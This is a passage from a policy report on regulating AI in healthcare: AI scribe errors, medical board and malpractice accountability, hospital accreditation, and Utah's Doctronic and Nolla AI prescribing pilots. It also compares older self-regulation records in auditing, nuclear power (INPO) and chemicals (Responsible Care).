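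A human had checked the output, as the guidance requires, but the check failed. FSMB and Ahpra would both expect the clinician to know something about the data behind the tool. Overall, the workshop's attendees thought that individual users cannot and should not be responsible for finding such flaws before a tool goes into use. They thought the responsibility should fall instead on developers, hospitals and the agencies that approve medical products, and one group concluded that "no device manufacturer should be self-regulating".

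Professional regulators have little power to act on that view. One attendee, discussing a dental clinic's faulty chatbot, explained that a regulator probably could not pursue the developer and would therefore focus on whoever had used or deployed the software. American boards are in the same position because, as FSMB notes, they regulate doctors and not tools. A chapter on Britain in the *Research Handbook on Health, AI and the Law* (2024), edited by Solaiman and Cohen, describes five main regulators with a role in healthcare AI, none of which oversees a system from development to use. It cites a 2019 report for the health service which found that no regulator directly oversaw the quality of training data, the problem in Maya's case.

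Smith and colleagues worry that professionals will become "moral crumple zones", the researcher M. C. Elish's term for people who absorb the blame when a larger system fails. They identify three conditions that together create this danger: an employer requires or encourages the use of AI, the professional has too little power to question it, and the professional keeps all the personal responsibility. Guidance that only repeats that the doctor is responsible meets the third condition without addressing the other two. Smith and colleagues suggest that regulators instead define adequate care. For example, a professional might have to confirm that a tool is approved for the intended use, follow its instructions, consider whether the output is plausible, and report errors.

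In September 2026, the regulators committed to developing shared principles on AI, according to the Professional Standards Authority's *PSA and 38 health and social care regulators and registers* (2026). This statement of intent came almost four years after ChatGPT's release. The same month, NHS doctors who led an independent commission published their own blueprint for regulating healthcare AI, according to Healthcare Today's *NHS doctor-led blueprint for AI use in healthcare issues safe adoption* (2026).

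The UK government says outdated law makes it hard for the GMC to protect the public quickly and adapt to changes in the workforce. It is consulting again on a new legal framework through the Department of Health and Social Care's *Reconsultation on reforming the General Medical Council's legislative framework* (2026). But the GMC can publish more detailed AI guidance without new powers, so outdated law explains slow discipline better than it explains vague guidance.

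### How a false note escapes notice

Doctors now use AI far more than they did when these bodies wrote their guidance. The GMC's *Doctors using AI share thoughts on its growing use in medicine*, published in October 2024, describes a survey in which 29% of nearly 1,000 British doctors had used some form of AI in the past year. *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, 2026), published in November 2026, reports a survey by Doximity, an online network for doctors, in which more than half of American doctors used AI every day. The surveys cover different countries and asked different questions, so they don't measure a trend precisely. Doximity also found that few doctors had clear rules for using AI, two and a half years after the FSMB's report.

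An AI scribe can introduce an error when it transcribes the conversation or when it turns the transcript into a note. It may mistranscribe accented speech, or fail to recognise a new drug because nobody has updated the software. It can also add something the patient never said. Even a perfect transcript may leave out important information, and Medical Protection's *AI scribe tools are missing essential non-verbal cues* calls for better regulatory guidance on that problem. Medical Protection defends doctors against claims and complaints, so it has an interest in clear rules.

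Errors in clinical notes are much harder to catch than a fabricated citation in a court filing. A note is private, and no opponent reads it looking for mistakes. It describes a conversation that usually only the doctor and patient heard. The next reader is probably a colleague who assumes the note is right and can't tell a false symptom from a real one by reading it. If the clinic has kept no recording, a later investigator may have only the doctor's and patient's memories to compare with the note.

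In another of the workshop's scenarios, a social worker with a heavy caseload uses AI to summarise a meeting with Kai. The summary wrongly records that Kai had suicidal thoughts. The social worker scans the transcript for a couple of minutes and submits the summary, which triggers an urgent mental health assessment that Kai finds distressing.

Kai's error is discovered because it has an effect that Kai can dispute. Omissions are more likely to stay hidden. If a scribe leaves out a patient's remark about chest pain, nobody may act on it, and when the patient later falls ill, there may be nothing to connect the illness with the omission. Workshop attendees noted that some harm from AI could take months or years to detect.

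The doctor who signs the note is the main safeguard, but clinics buy scribes to save that doctor's time. Suppose, with invented figures, that a scribe saves five minutes on each of 20 patients a day, or 100 minutes, and that checking each note properly takes three minutes, or 60 minutes a day. If the employer has filled all 100 minutes with extra appointments, the doctor has to skip the checks or work late. Attendees feared that employers would do this, and one group suggested that professionals could use a regulator's guidance to insist on enough time.

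Shryock (2026), in *Your AI scribe is saving you time*, warned doctors in October that lawyers, auditors and patients had begun to read AI-written notes closely. The AMA's rule that doctors should document AI use in the record would help these readers know which notes to question. Workshop attendees proposed something similar, along with a reporting scheme for patients modelled on the Yellow Card system, Britain's system for reporting side effects of medicines.

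### Discipline and malpractice

US medical boards can discipline a doctor for poor records without a rule specific to AI. According to the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB), failure to keep adequate records was the basis for 6% of all disciplinary actions by state boards from 2015 to 2019. FSMB warned that doctors will probably also be accountable for harm from inaccurate AI-written records, and it wants boards to keep their power to discipline doctors who use AI inappropriately. The 6% figure predates generative AI, so it doesn't show how boards have treated AI errors.

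Lawsuits provide little evidence so far. In *Why AI scribes are a malpractice risk, according to experts*, Brady (2026) reported in September that no public malpractice cases had been tied to AI scribes. Bill Satterwhite, a doctor and lawyer whom Brady interviewed, cautioned, "that doesn't mean there are zero". Claims can settle before anyone files a suit. Malpractice law also requires an injury, so a patient can't win damages for a false note that caused no harm. By contrast, a judge can fine a lawyer for a fake citation even if it had no effect on the case.

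The lack of public lawsuits is therefore weak evidence that AI scribes are accurate. It also doesn't show how often boards have disciplined doctors over AI, because discipline and malpractice are separate processes. Boards tend to learn of misconduct after it happens, and the FSMB suggested that they try using AI themselves to become less reactive.

The AMA notes that there is not yet a clear legal standard for how far a doctor may rely on an AI's diagnosis. A doctor could be negligent for choosing a tool without evidence that it works, or for using it on patients it was not designed for, and claiming not to know how it works will probably weaken the doctor's defence. As AI improves, refusing to use it might become negligent too. Workshop attendees in Britain also found little case law to guide them. The FSMB urged boards to check whether their state's legal definition of practising medicine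 covers care by something other than a human. This has become a practical question now that Utah is letting AI systems prescribe.

### Hospital accreditation

Hospitals choose many of the AI tools that doctors use, and a private accreditor may be able to influence hospitals where medical boards cannot. In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, issued recommendations on AI with the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health organisations and technology companies. Glenn Cohen, a Harvard law professor who reviewed the recommendations with colleagues in a medical journal, explained them in the Harvard Gazette's *AI is speeding into healthcare. Who should regulate it?*. Under the recommendations, hospitals should tell patients when AI directly affects their care, where appropriate, and obtain consent where relevant. They should also test and keep monitoring their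 AI tools, with more frequent monitoring where the risk to patients is higher.

The recommendations are voluntary for now, because the Joint Commission has not made them a condition of accreditation. If it did, hospitals would have a strong financial reason to comply. Its accreditation qualifies them to bill Medicare and Medicaid, the main public insurance programmes, though they can also qualify through another accreditor or a government inspection. Cohen therefore overstated the Joint Commission's power when he told the Harvard Gazette that hospitals in almost every state need its accreditation to bill these programmes. Still, losing accreditation is a serious threat, and a private body can use it without waiting for a legislature.

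Cohen's main objection is cost. People at major hospital systems told him that properly vetting a complex new algorithm and its introduction can cost $300,000 to $500,000. Vetting five would cost $1.5 million to $2.5 million, before the continuing cost of monitoring them. Most American hospitals are small community hospitals, and many could not afford it. They might have to give up AI altogether, although they may have the most to gain from a tool that supplies expertise they lack. These figures are second-hand, and simpler tools may cost much less to vet.

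Having every hospital repeat the same tests is also wasteful. Some local testing is unavoidable because, as Cohen notes, a system's performance can vary with a hospital's staff, training and resources. But hospitals could share the rest. The Biden administration proposed "assurance labs", private organisations that would work with the government to test algorithms against agreed standards on behalf of many hospitals. Cohen said the Trump administration agreed about the problem but had signalled that it disliked this solution and had not yet fully explained what it would do instead.

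## Utah's AI prescribing pilots and its medical licensing board

In January 2026 Utah became the first American state to let an AI system authorise prescription renewals, according to *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (Constantin, 2026). The system belongs to Doctronic, which also offers a free medical chatbot and $39 video visits with doctors. The AI can renew 191 common drugs, including birth control and psychiatric medications, for 30, 60 or 90 days at a time, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

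The patient answers questions about the drug and their medical history. The AI checks a national pharmacy database, then either authorises the renewal or passes the case to a doctor. It may not start a new drug, change a treatment or renew a controlled substance. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* gives the price as $4 a renewal.

In November 2026, *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (Tanner, 2026) reported that a licensed practitioner still authorised every renewal request. The plan is for the AI to renew prescriptions without a doctor, and news reports often describe it as already doing so.

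### How Utah waived its licensing law

Utah normally reserves prescribing to licensed practitioners. In 2024 its legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy that can temporarily suspend particular rules for a company and collect data on the results. The contract for this is a regulatory mitigation agreement. Doctronic's terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title:

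- The state's Division of Professional Licensing, which enforces the licensing laws, will not treat the AI's renewals as unlicensed practice while Doctronic keeps to the agreement.
- The Division will not pursue a doctor for unprofessional conduct merely for being the named prescriber on an AI renewal, if the doctor had no direct contact with the patient or another provider.
- Anyone the AI harms can still sue.
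- Doctronic must report every month on approvals, refusals and how often doctors agreed with the AI. It must also report complaints and any harm it learns of.
- The Office or Doctronic can end the agreement at any time, for any reason.

The protection for named prescribers differs sharply from ordinary medical guidance, which makes doctors responsible for whatever the AI produces. It doesn't clearly cover doctors who review and approve renewals, as they do now, and it would matter most once the AI renews prescriptions without that review.

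A state can't waive federal law. The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that federal law doesn't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions either, but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has signalled it won't intervene.

### The board's demand and the state's reply

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They had learned of it only after patients could use it. They argued that every renewal requires a clinician to reassess the patient, because doses need adjusting, side effects appear and new drugs interact with old ones. A patient who keeps renewing without that check might stay on the wrong treatment for years. They also wrote that "AI or other financial motivations" had overridden the duty to have medical professionals review such proposals first.

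The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the heads of the Division and the AI office replied that the pilot already met the standard of care because a doctor was reviewing every renewal, and that several medical professionals had vetted it before launch. They also reprimanded the board for writing outside a public meeting and reminded its members that they served "in an advisory capacity".

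The Division, rather than Utah's medical licensing board, controls licensing, and it had signed the waiver. Two months later the American College of Physicians (2026) wrote to the board as one would to a lobby group rather than a regulator, urging it to "advocate for" strong safeguards.

The board gained some influence. Fierce Healthcare reports that the AI office has since set up a joint working group with the board. In *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the board, state officials asked for help evaluating about 40 new proposals.

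### Nolla's acne prescriptions

On 5 October 2026, less than six months after the state's refusal, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which AI issues new prescriptions. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that members of the licensing board helped develop the pilot this time.

Adults with mild to moderate acne pay $4.99 a month, answer health questions and upload photographs of their faces. The AI chooses from preapproved topical treatments, and cases that need other drugs go to a clinician. Both companies' agreements reduce the doctor's role in stages.

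| Stage | Doctronic's renewals | Nolla's new prescriptions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A doctor approves every renewal | A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients |
| 2 | Doctors review decisions soon after the AI issues them | Doctors review decisions afterwards, up to the 500th patient |
| 3 | Doctors check a random sample | Doctors check a weekly sample |

The thresholds for Nolla come from *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026). Nolla's chief medical adviser described the second stage to KSL slightly differently, as covering about the next 500 patients.

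These numbers are large enough to reveal common mistakes but not rare ones. If doctors find no serious error in the first 100 prescriptions, the true rate of serious errors could still be about 3%, because a system with that rate would get through 100 cases without one about 5% of the time. After 500 cases without a serious error, the same reasoning gives an upper limit of about 0.6%. That may be good enough for acne creams, which seldom do serious harm, but it would be weak evidence for a riskier class of drug.

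Nolla's contract with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), forbids the company from using its terms of service to escape liability for harm. In ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), law professor Sara Gerke again raised the federal question of whether the system is a medical device that needed the FDA's permission.

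### The AMA's case against licensing AI

One long-term model that Utah's officials presented to the board was to license AI somewhat as states license physicians. The FDA would evaluate the AI's training, the state would monitor a "digital residency", and the Division would then enforce the rules as it does for doctors.

The AMA rejected this idea in a November 2026 policy that AI cannot hold a physician's licence. It accepts AI as a tool for supporting healthcare, which it distinguishes from practising medicine.

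In a joint statement on 30 September, the AMA and five specialty societies argued that physicians see patients in context, ask questions, exercise judgment and "take responsibility for the care they provide" (Littrell, 2026, *Six physician groups push back on claims that AI is better informed*). The day before, the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., had said that AI could give a better-informed second opinion than any doctor in the country.

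The argument from judgment depends on how well AI performs, so it may not last. In September the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla concluded in the medical journal *JAMA* that AI alone would probably do better than doctors at medicine's cognitive tasks, whether or not the doctors used AI. The AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, objected that some of the studies they relied on were simulations. His objection is a reason to run better studies, but it wouldn't justify a permanent ban if those studies favoured AI.

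The stronger argument for excluding AI from practice is about responsibility, because the threat of discipline does not deter software. But a company can pay damages, carry insurance and lose its permission to operate, so this argument better supports holding a company responsible than excluding AI.

### Are doctors protecting their market?

The Cicero Institute, a think tank founded by the technology investor Joe Lonsdale, suspects that professional boards will restrict AI to protect their members. Its model bill for state legislatures, *The AI Medical Services Act*, would license companies to provide medical care through AI. A new board of 11 members, only one of them a physician, would regulate these companies. The governor could dismiss any member without cause.

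Any rule that limits what AI may do, or makes it harder for companies to enter the market, would need a two-thirds vote. If all 11 members vote, a rule would need eight votes to pass, so four members could block it. The bill also presumes that an AI service is lawful unless someone identifies a specific risk.

The suspicion has some basis. North Carolina's dentists used their board to drive out non-dentists who whitened teeth for less. Doctronic charges $4 for an AI prescription renewal, about a tenth of the $39 it charges for a visit with a doctor, so Utah's doctors stand to lose income if AI takes over routine care.

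But the Utah letter is poor evidence of protectionism. Unlike the dentists, the Utah board gave clinical reasons and asked a state agency to act instead of threatening competitors itself. Three of the 11 signatories were physician assistants, whose right to prescribe in Utah came from a recent expansion of the law. None of this rules out self-interest, since a self-interested board would also talk about safety.

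The supermajority rule is a crude remedy because it makes a well-founded safety rule as hard to pass as a protectionist one. The bill's backers have interests too. According to its summary, the bill would "give investors the certainty they need", and it would also cap some damages for companies in their trial period. If the technologists on the new board came from companies seeking licences, the board would have the same conflict of interest as the dental board, with a different industry in charge.

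### What the safety and access data show

The main evidence on safety is Doctronic's results for its first five months, as summarised by Fierce Healthcare. Out of every 100 requests, the AI recommended renewing 72. The first doctor to review these agreed with about 66 and wanted more information about the other six. A second doctor then reviewed those six, and about two were still not approved by either doctor. When the AI declined to renew and escalated a case on clinical grounds, doctors thought it was too cautious 31% of the time.

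Agreement of 91% may be about as high as one could expect, because officials told the board that the reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with one another. But the sample was small, and the reviewers were doctors who worked for Doctronic. They also relied on the information the AI had collected, so if it failed to ask about a new symptom, the doctor might approve the renewal for the same mistaken reason, and the error would count as agreement. The state has started an independent evaluation.

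In its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported no serious safety incidents about three months into the pilot. Outside testers had found vulnerabilities that someone deliberately misusing the system might exploit, but the office thought its safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. The state later removed one drug from the list. Because a doctor approved every renewal, this record can't show how safe the AI would be alone.

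There is even less evidence on whether the pilot improves access, though the need is real. According to Doctronic's proposal, all but five of Utah's counties have a shortage of primary care doctors in at least some areas. A patient who runs out of blood pressure medicine while waiting for an appointment is also at risk. But the state admitted that it did not yet have "robust evidence on benefits", and the pilot can't save doctors much time while they review every request. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle attributes about 30% of the harm from missed medication to difficulty getting prescriptions. That figure includes harm to people who can't afford their drugs, and a cheaper renewal only partly helps them.

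These results don't support either side's strongest position. The board's demand for immediate suspension was hard to justify on safety grounds while a doctor was checking every renewal, although its complaint about consultation was fair. Cicero's presumption in favour of AI requires regulators to identify specific risks before anyone has measured how the system performs unsupervised. *CHAI’s CEO on how state AI sandboxes could fill the evidence gap* (Hughes, 2026) reports that Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, thinks the industry's main obstacle is proving that its tools work. Utah's stages are a reasonable way to get that proof, provided someone other than the company decides when to move to the next stage.

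Randomised trials would provide better evidence. *Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li et al., 2026) reports one at a Chinese hospital, covering more than 10,000 outpatient visits. Offering patients a chatbot before their appointments cut the share who received a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from 87%, and increased testing by 2.7 points, from 23%. Short-term outcomes did not seem to get worse. The chatbot only gave advice, so the trial doesn't show whether AI can prescribe safely. But the chatbot cautioned against drugs far more than against tests, which Chen and colleagues attribute to developers' fear of liability. If they are right, an AI company's legal caution can change patients' treatment without any medical regulator considering it.

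### The limit of a profession's power

A medical board can tell doctors how to use AI because it can threaten their licences, or advise a body that can. Doctronic's software has no licence to revoke. Regulators could in principle still constrain it through the doctors whose names appear on its prescriptions, but Utah has waived much of that power too. This leaves the profession with only persuasion, expert advice and whatever influence its standards have in malpractice suits.

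Doctors have more protection where states haven't granted waivers. Quarles' *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals* notes that most states' laws assume a human prescriber, and some states have passed laws to keep prescribing a human task. The AMA's policy binds no state, but it gives doctors a common position to argue for as legislatures consider AI bills. Tanner reports that state legislators introduced more than 280 bills on AI in healthcare in the first half of 2026, and that 33 had become law by the end of July.

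Utah's government is now drafting the kind of rules for AI companies that its medical board couldn't impose. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes a 24 November proposal that would let AI act before a clinician's review only under a waiver agreement. No agreement could waive malpractice liability. Patients could sue the developer of such a system as if the developer were a healthcare provider, and could recover the full amount from any one of the parties that control the system.

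The draft also defines "meaningful review" more strictly than the pilots do. A clinician must evaluate the specific output for the specific patient before it takes effect, with enough time and information to reject it. Checking a sample doesn't count, nor does checking after the prescription has reached the patient. By that definition, the later stages of both pilots have no meaningful review.

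## Auditing, nuclear power and chemicals: three older records of self-regulation

Generative AI has been in wide use for only four years, which is too short a time to tell from any profession's experience with it whether self-regulation lasts once public attention moves on. Auditors, nuclear operators and chemical companies have much longer records of self-regulation. Their inspectors examined companies rather than individual licence holders, so these industries are also a closer match for frontier AI developers than law or medicine.

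### How auditors reviewed one another

Auditors check a company's accounts on behalf of investors, although the company pays them. American auditors need a personal licence from a state board of accountancy, but from 1977 until 2002 other audit firms carried out the routine inspections of large audit firms.

After congressional investigators criticised the auditing profession in the 1970s, its main association, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), offered peer review, partly to avoid a government inspector. Every three years, a firm that audited public companies hired another firm to examine its quality controls. The reviewers read the firm's policies, checked the files of a sample of audits and published an opinion on whether the controls worked. The largest firms reviewed each other, and none ever failed a review.

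A Public Oversight Board monitored the programme, but it could not discipline anyone and depended on the firms for money. In 2000, the AICPA section that funded the board refused to pay for special reviews of whether audit firms were staying independent of their clients.

Enron, a Houston energy company, went bankrupt on 2 December 2001 after admitting that it had overstated its profits for years. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned $52 million from Enron in 2000, more than half of it for work other than auditing. A month after the bankruptcy, Andersen announced that Deloitte & Touche had reviewed its quality controls and given them a clean opinion.

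Deloitte had not examined the Enron audit. Peer reviewers generally left disputed audits to a separate committee, which looked for weaknesses in a firm's system and did not rule on the audit itself. Even competent, honest reviewers could therefore miss a disastrous audit. Enron doesn't prove that peer review was useless, since nobody would have noticed any scandals it prevented. But a clean peer review opinion gave investors little information about the audits they most needed to worry about.

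Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which became law on 30 July 2002, 240 days after the bankruptcy. That is well under half the time the ABA later took to publish its opinion on AI, so legislatures can act quickly after a scandal. The Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a private non-profit corporation overseen by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The PCAOB writes auditing standards and inspects firms with more than 100 public clients every year and the rest at least every three years. It can fine a firm or bar it from auditing public companies. Only two of the board's five members may be accountants.

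### The audit board in 2026

The PCAOB still operates, having survived a proposal to fold it into the SEC. The SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, conceded to a senator that the PCAOB cost $400 million a year and that the SEC had found only $100 million in savings to cover it (Roland, 2025, *US SEC's Atkins acknowledges $300 million shortfall in absorbing PCAOB*).

The SEC has reshaped the PCAOB instead. It appoints the board's members and must approve its budget and any change to auditing standards. In January the SEC appointed four new members, including a chairman who is a retired partner of Ernst & Young, one of the largest audit firms (Thomson Reuters, *SEC Chairman Atkins expects new PCAOB members to bring board back*, 2026). The PCAOB's 2026 budget fell by 9.4% to $362.1 million, and its 2027 budget is $350 million (Umesh, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*, 2026).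 The 2027 budget is about an eighth smaller than the 2025 budget. In August the PCAOB was also planning to close its investor advocate's office (Cohn, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*, 2026).

The PCAOB still uses its powers. In November it moved to strip 97 firms of their registration, which *PCAOB Strips 97 Audit Firms of Registration* (O'Bannon, 2026) describes as the largest mass revocation in its history. But a handful of firms audit most large American companies, so the 97 are probably small.

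Sarbanes-Oxley stopped audit firms from blocking inquiries by withholding money, a weakness that had crippled the old oversight board. Public companies and brokers instead pay the PCAOB's main fee, set at $306 million for 2026 (Thomson Reuters, *SEC approves PCAOB's 2026 budget with major cuts to spending*, 2026). But the PCAOB now depends on the SEC, whose priorities change with the administration.

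### Why nuclear operators accepted inspection

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Later that year, the utilities that ran America's nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect the plants. INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) states that every company that operates or builds a commercial nuclear plant in the country has been a member continuously.

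INPO and the utilities jointly write performance objectives, which often go beyond federal requirements. A team then studies a plant's data and watches its staff at work. The team includes experienced people from other utilities, which lent more than 600 for short assignments in 2006. The team lists areas for improvement, briefs the utility's chief executive and later checks that the plant has made the corrections.

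INPO also gives each plant a numerical rating, which in the past ran from 1 for excellent to 5. It keeps the reports confidential, but it has honoured the top-rated plants at an annual conference of chief executives, so executives whose plants missed the top rating are exposed in front of their peers.

After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, a presidential commission studied INPO as a possible model for offshore drilling. INPO was then inspecting 104 reactors at 66 sites every 24 months, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*. It now also monitors plants between visits. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), Place describes a shared data platform that lets a utility compare its reactors with each other and with the rest of the industry.

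*Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees's standard study of INPO, is so named because an accident at the worst plant could ruin the owners of the best. Part of this shared risk is legal. Under the Price-Anderson Act, every reactor operator in the country must contribute if an accident causes more damage than the plant's own insurance covers. Jack Devanney, a blogger and harsh critic of the federal regulator, calls this a "suicide pact" and says it led to INPO's creation.

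The law can't be the whole explanation, because in 1979 it capped each contribution at $5 million per reactor, and Congress did not raise the cap to $63 million until 1988. Utilities had more to lose from public opinion. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling observed that although the damage at Three Mile Island was contained, the reaction to it had kept the industry from expanding for more than three decades.

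### The regulator and the insurer behind INPO

INPO cannot fine a utility or close a plant. If a member ignores its findings, INPO's chief executive can approach the utility's chief executive and then its board. The last step is to suspend the utility's membership, which INPO had never needed to do by 2007. Suspension would make it harder for the utility to get insurance. Most of the pressure comes from that threat, because the industry's collective insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, may read INPO's evaluations for problems that affect whether it can cover a plant.

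The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, can close a plant. INPO normally shares its findings about a plant only with the utility. But King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that INPO has twice revealed an assessment to the NRC, which ordered a shutdown in one case. They quote Rees, who calls the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet".

Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania, shows how much the regulator mattered. INPO had criticised the plant for years without much effect. In March 1987 the NRC shut it down after learning that operators had slept on duty in the control room. INPO then denounced the utility's managers to its board, and the company's two top executives left in 1988. INPO's criticism had more force once the plant was closed and losing money.

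### Did INPO make plants safer?

American nuclear plants improved greatly after 1979. In the early 1980s a typical plant produced 63% of the electricity it could have at full power, and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007, according to INPO, the median output was above 91% and most plants had no automatic shutdowns. Workers' radiation doses and industrial accident rates had each fallen by a factor of seven.

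INPO's contribution to the improvement in safety is uncertain. All the operators joined, so there are no non-members to compare them with. The NRC tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, and operators were gaining experience. Utilities also had commercial reasons to keep their reactors running. Rees judged INPO highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents, but based this on a detailed case study rather than a measurement of INPO's effect.

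INPO also missed serious damage at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, as did the NRC. In 2002 workers there found that acid had eaten a large hole in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold in the pressure. INPO later called the discovery a defining moment for the industry and added checks of each plant's safety culture.

### Responsible Care

Chemical companies also had reason to fear being blamed for each other's accidents. In December 1984 a leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and polls found that most Americans didn't distinguish one chemical company from another. Between 1980 and 1990 the share with an unfavourable view of the industry rose from 40% to 58%. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council, adopted a programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership.

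Its codes contained more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. A company had to reduce waste, for instance, but could choose how much and which kind. King and Lenox point out that a programme to save office paper could have qualified. Companies assessed their own progress each year and sent the association a report signed by the chief executive. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member, but by 2000, when King and Lenox published their study, it had never expelled one for failing to meet the codes.

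King and Lenox compared members with non-members, using data on 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. The emissions figures came from the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal database to which facilities must report. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by how dangerous they are, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then asked whether each facility was dirty for its size and type:

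*relative emissions = actual weighted emissions − emissions expected for a facility of that size in that sub-industry and year*

Firms that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members of Responsible Care. In the main comparison, members then improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each firm with itself over time, but that method relies only on firms that joined or left, and few did. They therefore warned against concluding that Responsible Care had made its members worse. They were more confident that it hadn't made members improve faster than other firms.

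The whole industry cut its weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. A comparison with the years before Responsible Care suggests that non-members began to improve faster, while members kept improving at about the same rate. One possible reason is that membership shielded companies from public pressure, which then fell more heavily on non-members.

### Separating the programme from its members

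If dirty firms are more likely to join, a simple comparison may make the programme look responsible for problems its members already had. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to correct for this in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* by using facts about a company's other plants. Suppose local pressure in New Jersey pushes Dow Chemical to clean up a plant there. Joining Responsible Care then costs Dow less, and if Dow joins, its Louisiana plant becomes a member too. The pressure in New Jersey has changed the Louisiana plant's membership without directly changing its pollution, so any resulting change in the plant's pollution should be due to the programme.

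In the final 2013 version, which covers 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution at the average plant was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase was equal to roughly four years of reductions.

The method assumes that what Dow learns at a plant in New Jersey doesn't help it to reduce pollution at one in Louisiana, which is questionable for a company that shares engineers and technology between plants. The estimated size of the effect also changed between versions. An earlier draft, with 2,735 plants, found no average reduction in pollution per employee, and found an increase of 7% to 9% in only some of its calculations. Neither version found that the programme made the average member plant cleaner, which is a safer conclusion than any particular percentage.

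The same two researchers, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, found the opposite for accidents in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013). They estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year per 100 plants, a reduction of 69.3%. When they matched members with similar non-members, the estimated reduction was only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, but even that implied savings of $180 million a year.

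These results are compatible because an explosion destroys the company's own plant and may kill its own workers, while most of the harm from routine pollution falls on other people. A company that learns a safer way to run a plant has good reason to adopt it even without the threat of punishment, but it has less reason to pay for cleaner air.

### Outside auditors arrive

In 2002 the association announced that independent auditors would have to certify its members. Terry Yosie, speaking for the association, responded to the critical research that year by saying that a modern management system had replaced the old codes (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, Duke Chronicle, 2002). Certification began in 2005, and every member had to complete its audits by the end of 2007.

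*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared the change in emissions at member plants with the change elsewhere in the industry, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. It found that third-party certification had no statistically detectable effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) used the same approach on 1,136 facilities and found no significant effect on the frequency or severity of accidents.

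A study that finds no effect can miss a small benefit, but there is also reason to expect little benefit from certification. Vidovic and colleagues explain in an earlier draft that the auditors certify that a company has a system for setting and checking its environmental goals. The certificate does not require the company to meet any particular level of pollution, so a company can pass with modest goals, much as Andersen passed a review of its quality controls.

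Membership did benefit companies. Li and Khanna (2018), in *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?*, found that members had fewer planned government inspections than non-members, and that those inspections may have been more lenient. If inspectors treat membership as a sign of good behaviour, a weak programme can reduce the inspections that would have exposed its weakness.

### When self-regulation has held

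| Arrangement | Who inspected | Who could punish | Could members leave? | Outside threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit peer review, to 2002 | Another audit firm, which the reviewed firm hired | The AICPA could expel a firm; the SEC and state boards had separate powers | Yes, though from 1990 partners would lose AICPA membership | Legislation, which came only after Enron |
| PCAOB, since 2002 | Its own staff | The PCAOB, under the SEC | Only by giving up public-company audits | Federal law already applies |
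| INPO | Its staff and people from other utilities | INPO could suspend a member; the NRC could close a plant | In theory, but insurance would be hard to get | Plant closures and public opposition |
| Responsible Care, to 2004 | Members assessed themselves | The association could expel a member | Yes, and stay in business | New regulation and public distrust |
| Responsible Care, since 2005 | Independent auditors | The association could expel a member | Yes, and stay in business | New regulation and public distrust |

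In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, Andrew King concludes that effective programmes draw on outside coercion, from activist groups or the threat of regulation, and evaluate members clearly and impartially. The record supports the first condition better than the second. Responsible Care's results didn't measurably change after it brought in independent auditors, while INPO relies heavily on inspectors from the industry. Andersen's reviewers were as expert as anyone, but expertise wasn't enough.

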